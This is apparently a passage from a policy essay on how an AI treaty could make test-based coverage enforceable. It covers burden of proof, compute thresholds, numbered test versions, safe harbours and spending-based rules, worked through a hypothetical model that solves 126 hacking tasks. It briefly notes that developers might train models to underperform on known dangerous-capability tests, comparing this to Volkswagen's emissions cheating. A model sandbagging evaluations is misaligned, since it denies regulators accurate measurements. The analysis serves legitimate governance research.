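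But developers do not hold all the evidence. Veerpalu complained that he could not bear the burden because others had compiled the documents and his requests for information had failed. Similarly, an authority knows how it chose the tasks, checked the marking and set up the network. If the tasks are secret, the developer cannot repeat the test. It makes sense to divide the burden by subject, with developers proving facts about the model and the authority proving facts about the test.

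The state also imposes the penalty, and it can spread the cost of better testing across many cases. A small company that modifies someone else's model may be unable to pay for five runs of a difficult hacking test, let alone an expert to dispute the results. And an authority that wins whenever the evidence is unclear has little reason to improve its test. WADA reset its growth hormone limits using more data only after losing a case over them. But the loss meant that an athlete who may well have doped escaped his ban, and AP reported that growth hormone testing stopped for a time.

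The weight of these arguments depends on the measure. A short delay for a security review does limited damage if it proves unnecessary, so a law could reasonably presume coverage from a score of 126 and let the developer rebut it. A fine or a prison sentence punishes someone for what they did, so the authority should have to prove that the treaty covers the model before imposing one. If its only evidence is a single run with 126 successes, the authority can run the test four more times before it brings the case. The developer cannot do this if the tasks are secret.

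## Proposals for making test-based coverage clearer and enforceable

Rules on proof determine who loses when a test result is unclear. Legal scholars and policy researchers have also proposed ways to tell developers clearly whether a treaty covers their models before they can be punished. No country has tried any of these proposals on AI under a treaty, although the EU uses a compute threshold and official designations in its own law.

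### How a clear rule can miss the danger

A legislature that wants to prevent something hard to define usually regulates something easier to identify, known as a proxy. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, calls a rule misspecified when its proxy does not serve its purpose. In 1991, the United States restricted exports of computers that could perform more than 195 million operations per second, because other countries might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so the government raised the limit six times, to 85 billion by the end of 2000. By then anyone could link cheap machines, each below the limit, into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. Exporters could still easily check whether a machine was over the limit, but the limit now did little to stop other countries from designing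 weapons. The government kept this measure until 2006.

The 200 hacking tasks could fail in the same way. One copy of a small model might solve 90 tasks alone, while ten copies dividing up the work might solve 130, and a test of one copy would miss this. Developers may also learn to beat the test. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* describes how Volkswagen wrote software that recognised emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, another Institute for Law & AI article, warns that developers might train models to do badly on known tests of dangerous capabilities.

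The case for precision is that a rule like "Speed Limit 55" is easier to obey and enforce than "drive safely", even though some driving at 50 is dangerous and some at 60 is safe. *Legal Considerations* points out that when a law's scope is unclear, some companies do more than it requires and others break it by mistake. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, criticise compute thresholds but still want a bright line, because they think a test with several qualitative parts would discourage innovation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that laws written for one technology become brittle, and prefers the general rules of the common law. The common-law approach would suit a treaty badly, since many countries have no common law and lawsuits usually come after the harm.

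Precision matters even more in criminal law, because a court may refuse to enforce a vague offence. Legislators can keep the precise number and require regular checks on whether it still identifies dangerous models. California's SB 53, for example, requires a state department to assess the law's definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* also recommends a clause that states the law's purpose and requires courts to interpret every provision in line with it. This could help with administrative decisions, but a judge who used it to convict the developer of a dangerous model that solved 115 tasks, below the threshold, would be extending the offence beyond its text. The clause would be more useful as an instruction to the body that revises the test.

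A threshold can also be deliberately cautious. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends a margin of safety and thresholds that are "good, not perfect". Suppose experts think serious danger begins when a model completes about 140 tasks, and the treaty sets its threshold at 120. The law then clearly applies to a developer whose model completes 126, even if few people think the model is dangerous and the developer considers the threshold too strict.

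### Compute decides who must take the test

Others also support Heim and Koessler's approach of using compute to select models for testing and the test results to set the duties. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* describes a similar two-stage system. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also treats compute as an initial filter at best in its *Issue Brief*.

The first stage gives companies clear notice, because a training run of 10²⁵ operations is too large to carry out by accident. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds*, one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. A run of 10²⁵ operations would therefore need about 53,000 such chips running at full speed for a week.

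A compute filter that triggers compulsory testing also removes a developer's reason not to look for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that developers have an incentive not to investigate or disclose dangerous properties if those properties trigger the law.

However, it is not always clear what counts as compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include operations spent on generating artificial training data, restarting a failed run, or running an experiment that did not improve the model. The EU's AI Act counts artificial data and fine-tuning, while Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. A model that used 9 × 10²⁴ operations in its main run and 1.5 × 10²⁴ on artificial data and fine-tuning would be over the EU's 10²⁵ threshold by the Act's count but under it by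 Heim and Koessler's. The legislature can remove this doubt by listing what counts, but it is harder to agree on the threshold. The four treaty proposals for which *How to Catch a GPU* gives figures would ban training above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Three also have a lower limit for licensing or monitoring, which would be a natural point at which to require a test.

Small but capable models are the biggest gap in coverage. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, which beat many larger models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think training it almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing regime imposes duties based on the compute such models use for each answer.

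Supporters reply that an authority could designate a dangerous small model individually, as the EU can. It could also start testing at a lower level of training compute, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls a safety buffer. If later refinements can improve a model as much as using 20 times more training compute would, a regulator worried about models at 10²⁶ operations would start testing at 5 × 10²⁴. This would cover many harmless models, but their developers would only have to get them tested.

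A treaty also has to deal with false reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing thresholds rely on developers' own figures. Cloud companies bill by the hour for each chip, so their records can be used to check reports from private customers, but not from a government that trains models in its own data centre.

Suppose the treaty requires a test for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the developer used 3 × 10²⁶. The developer knew before training that the model would have to be tested, and the model's score of 126 solved tasks determines only whether it needs a security review. If the developer had used 4 × 10²⁵ operations, nobody would have had to run the test, and a score of 126 would have no legal effect unless the authority designated the model.

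### An official decision before any duty

Even with a compute filter, a developer is still unsure how its model will score. That uncertainty matters less if the authority issues a formal coverage determination, because the developer's duty to hold back the release starts only when it receives the authority's order. The offence is disobeying that order, whatever score the developer had expected.

American chemicals law works the other way round. The Environmental Protection Agency lists substances that companies make or have made in the country, and *Legal Considerations* explains that any substance not on the list counts as new and needs permission. A treaty could similarly restrict every new model above a compute threshold until the authority had examined it. Either system gives developers a definite answer that they can look up. If officials are slow, designation leaves the public exposed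 to a dangerous model, while the chemicals approach keeps a harmless one off the market. A register of frontier models would help in both cases, because an authority can send an order only to a developer it knows about. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, treats such registers as part of the basic infrastructure that AI law needs.

If the authority finishes its test on 1 March and the developer receives the order on 10 March, a release on 5 March is lawful and one on 15 March is an offence.

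Critics can object that an order could come too late, after a model has already become dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous properties to emerge mostly during training, when they are hardest to measure. Before releasing a powerful model, a company might also use it internally, for example to trade on financial markets, or lose secrets to a foreign government.

Emergency orders can fill part of this gap, and the EU's AI Act and some American bills already provide for urgent action. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* gives an example of how fast a government can move. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, Nvidia modified its chips to comply and kept selling them there. On 17 October 2023 the Commerce Department announced a rule against the modified chips. It waived the usual 30-day wait, and the rule took effect in less than a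 week.

Commerce knew about those chips because they were on sale, but officials may know nothing about a half-trained model in a company's data centre. So an emergency power is of little use unless developers have to test and report during training. Scholefield and colleagues would require evaluations during development, at intervals that the national AI safety institutes approve. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes to measure models that designated companies use only internally. Its hypothetical research agent scores 0.70 for autonomy, with a plausible range from 0.55 to 0.85. A score that uncertain might justify an urgent inspection but would be weak support for a penalty.

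The developer's half-trained model might solve only 105 tasks in January, so an emergency order could not rely on the 120-task threshold. It would have to be based on a finding of danger, which is a much vaguer standard. That vagueness is tolerable in a short order to one company, because the order specifies what the company must do and a court can review it quickly. The temporary power in *Touby* depended on a similar finding.

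Heim and Koessler propose an alternative that does not depend on anyone noticing an emergency. The compute threshold would trigger precautions from the start, and regulators could lift them if they proved unnecessary. The developer would then have to protect its model against theft from the first day of training, and the order in March would add only the review. This addresses theft better than an emergency order, which cannot recover a stolen model. It would restrict risky internal use only if the precautions also covered such use.

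### Numbered versions of the test

The order has to identify the test used, and the test's name alone may not be enough. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, combines many benchmarks into one scale. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that Anthropic reported a score of about 161 for Claude Mythos Preview but used its own selection of benchmarks, so the score was not directly comparable with public ones. If a treaty applied to models "above 155 on the index", a court would have to decide which selection of benchmarks the treaty meant.

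Drafters could instead put the full test protocol in an annex, number each version, and apply a new version only after a fixed delay. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to meet the AI Act's duties, already promise something similar for their own safety frameworks. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they must give each update a version number, a date and an explanation of the changes. The experts who led its drafting want the Commission to review the chapter regularly, such as every two years, so that companies can plan. They would allow updates to take effect immediately only in very rare cases.

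The draft treaty in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) lets a technical body choose and update its test methods, and the article on testing does not mention a delay before updates take effect. The omission does little harm there because the results only inform later limits, but it would be a serious gap in a treaty that made coverage depend on the test.

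American regulations normally take effect 30 to 60 days after publication, but a training run can last longer. Drafters could let a developer keep using the version of the tests that was in force when it registered the training run, perhaps for a year. However, two models with identical abilities might then have different legal status.

Any delay also keeps an outdated test in force, as the supercomputer limits show. Issues in Science and Technology recommends a sunset clause, under which a test lapses unless someone confirms that it still works. This is sensible for research benchmarks but risky in a statute. If version 3 expired on 30 June and version 4 was late, the law would cover no models on 1 July. An expiry date should therefore trigger an urgent review and leave the old version in force until its replacement is ready.

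A treaty could list in advance which changes to a test apply immediately, such as a corrected answer key, and which must wait, such as allowing a model more attempts. American guidance similarly asks makers of AI medical devices to set out in advance how they will modify a device and check each change.

The treaty should let developers choose to use a corrected version of the test software before it takes effect. Suppose the seven disputed solutions from the model that scored 126 exploited a fault in version 3.1, and version 3.2 repairs the fault but applies only from September. The model's corrected score is 119, which is below the threshold, but the delay, which is meant to protect developers, would keep its developer under the review duty all summer.

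### Advance rulings and safe harbours

A developer that is still unsure how the authority will read the protocol could request an advance ruling, which is a binding answer given before the developer acts. The developer could ask whether solutions that exploit a software fault count, or whether a refined version of its model needs a new test. A ruling can settle such questions of method, but not what a model will score. An overworked authority might take months to reply, so drafters could set a deadline. If it missed the deadline, the authority could not penalise the developer for following a reasonable reading of the protocol.

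A safe harbour protects a company from penalties if it has taken specified steps. Here, a developer would be protected if it ran the current protocol in good faith, kept the records and its model scored below 120, even if the authority later got a higher score. The EU's Code of Practice gives companies a recognised way to meet their duties once the law applies to them. A treaty would have to extend this idea to the question of whether a model is covered.

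Suppose the model scored 117 in the developer's own test in February, the developer released it, and it scored 126 in the authority's test in May. Two runs will differ by nine or more tasks almost 40% of the time if the model's true success rate is 60% and the tasks are independent. The safe harbour would prevent a fine for the months before the authority's decision, but the developer would need a security review to keep selling the model. If the developer's own test had given 126, the safe harbour would not protect it.

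A safe harbour could reward weak testing, because scores depend on the testers' skill and a dishonest developer could choose a weak team on purpose. To qualify for the protection, a developer should therefore have to hand over its transcripts and disclose any higher score it has seen, and the protection should end when the authority reports a different result. Even then, an honest developer with poor testers might release a dangerous model without penalty. This is probably acceptable if the authority can still stop further sales, but not if the developer publishes the weights. Drafters could require an official test before weights are published.

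Safe harbours can become obsolete too. In 1992, the US Congress let people copy music at home if makers of digital recording equipment paid royalties. It expected digital tape to become the standard and excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player that copied songs from hard drives, the Ninth Circuit held that the law did not apply. An AI safe harbour would last longer if it required the current version of the protocol and did not name a particular tool or type of model.

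### Rules that depend on the developer's spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these questions by regulating large companies instead of individual models. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

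A company can find its spending in its accounts, and spending changes more slowly than technology. The law would not have to define when a modified model becomes a new one, because the company would regularly report on everything it was training, storing or selling. The rules could also cover risks that no model test measures, such as a disloyal employee or a stolen algorithm. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this to banking, where a firm's mistake can suddenly make a safe product dangerous.

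Their sample clause counts research only if it aims at models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and a company could still dispute whether its research has that aim. A company might also split its spending among subsidiaries. The two authors reply that courts already know how to treat related companies as one, and that such splitting would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms.

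They say less about dangerous models from developers that spend less. They accept that regulating big companies may not be enough if such models spread widely, and admit that they have no very good answer. This is a serious weakness for a treaty. Parties would also need rules for exchange rates and for state laboratories whose budgets are secret.

If the developer whose model solved 126 tasks spent $900 million last year and plans to spend $950 million this year, the Carnegie clause does not apply to it. A rival that spent $1.2 billion has to comply even if its best model solves only 40 tasks. Both companies know before they train anything whether the clause applies to them, but only the rival, whose model is much worse at hacking, has any duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a mixed rule that applies to any company that has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁶ operations.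 The first developer's training run used 3 × 10²⁶ operations, so this rule would apply to it whatever its budget, and it would have to report its 126 solutions.
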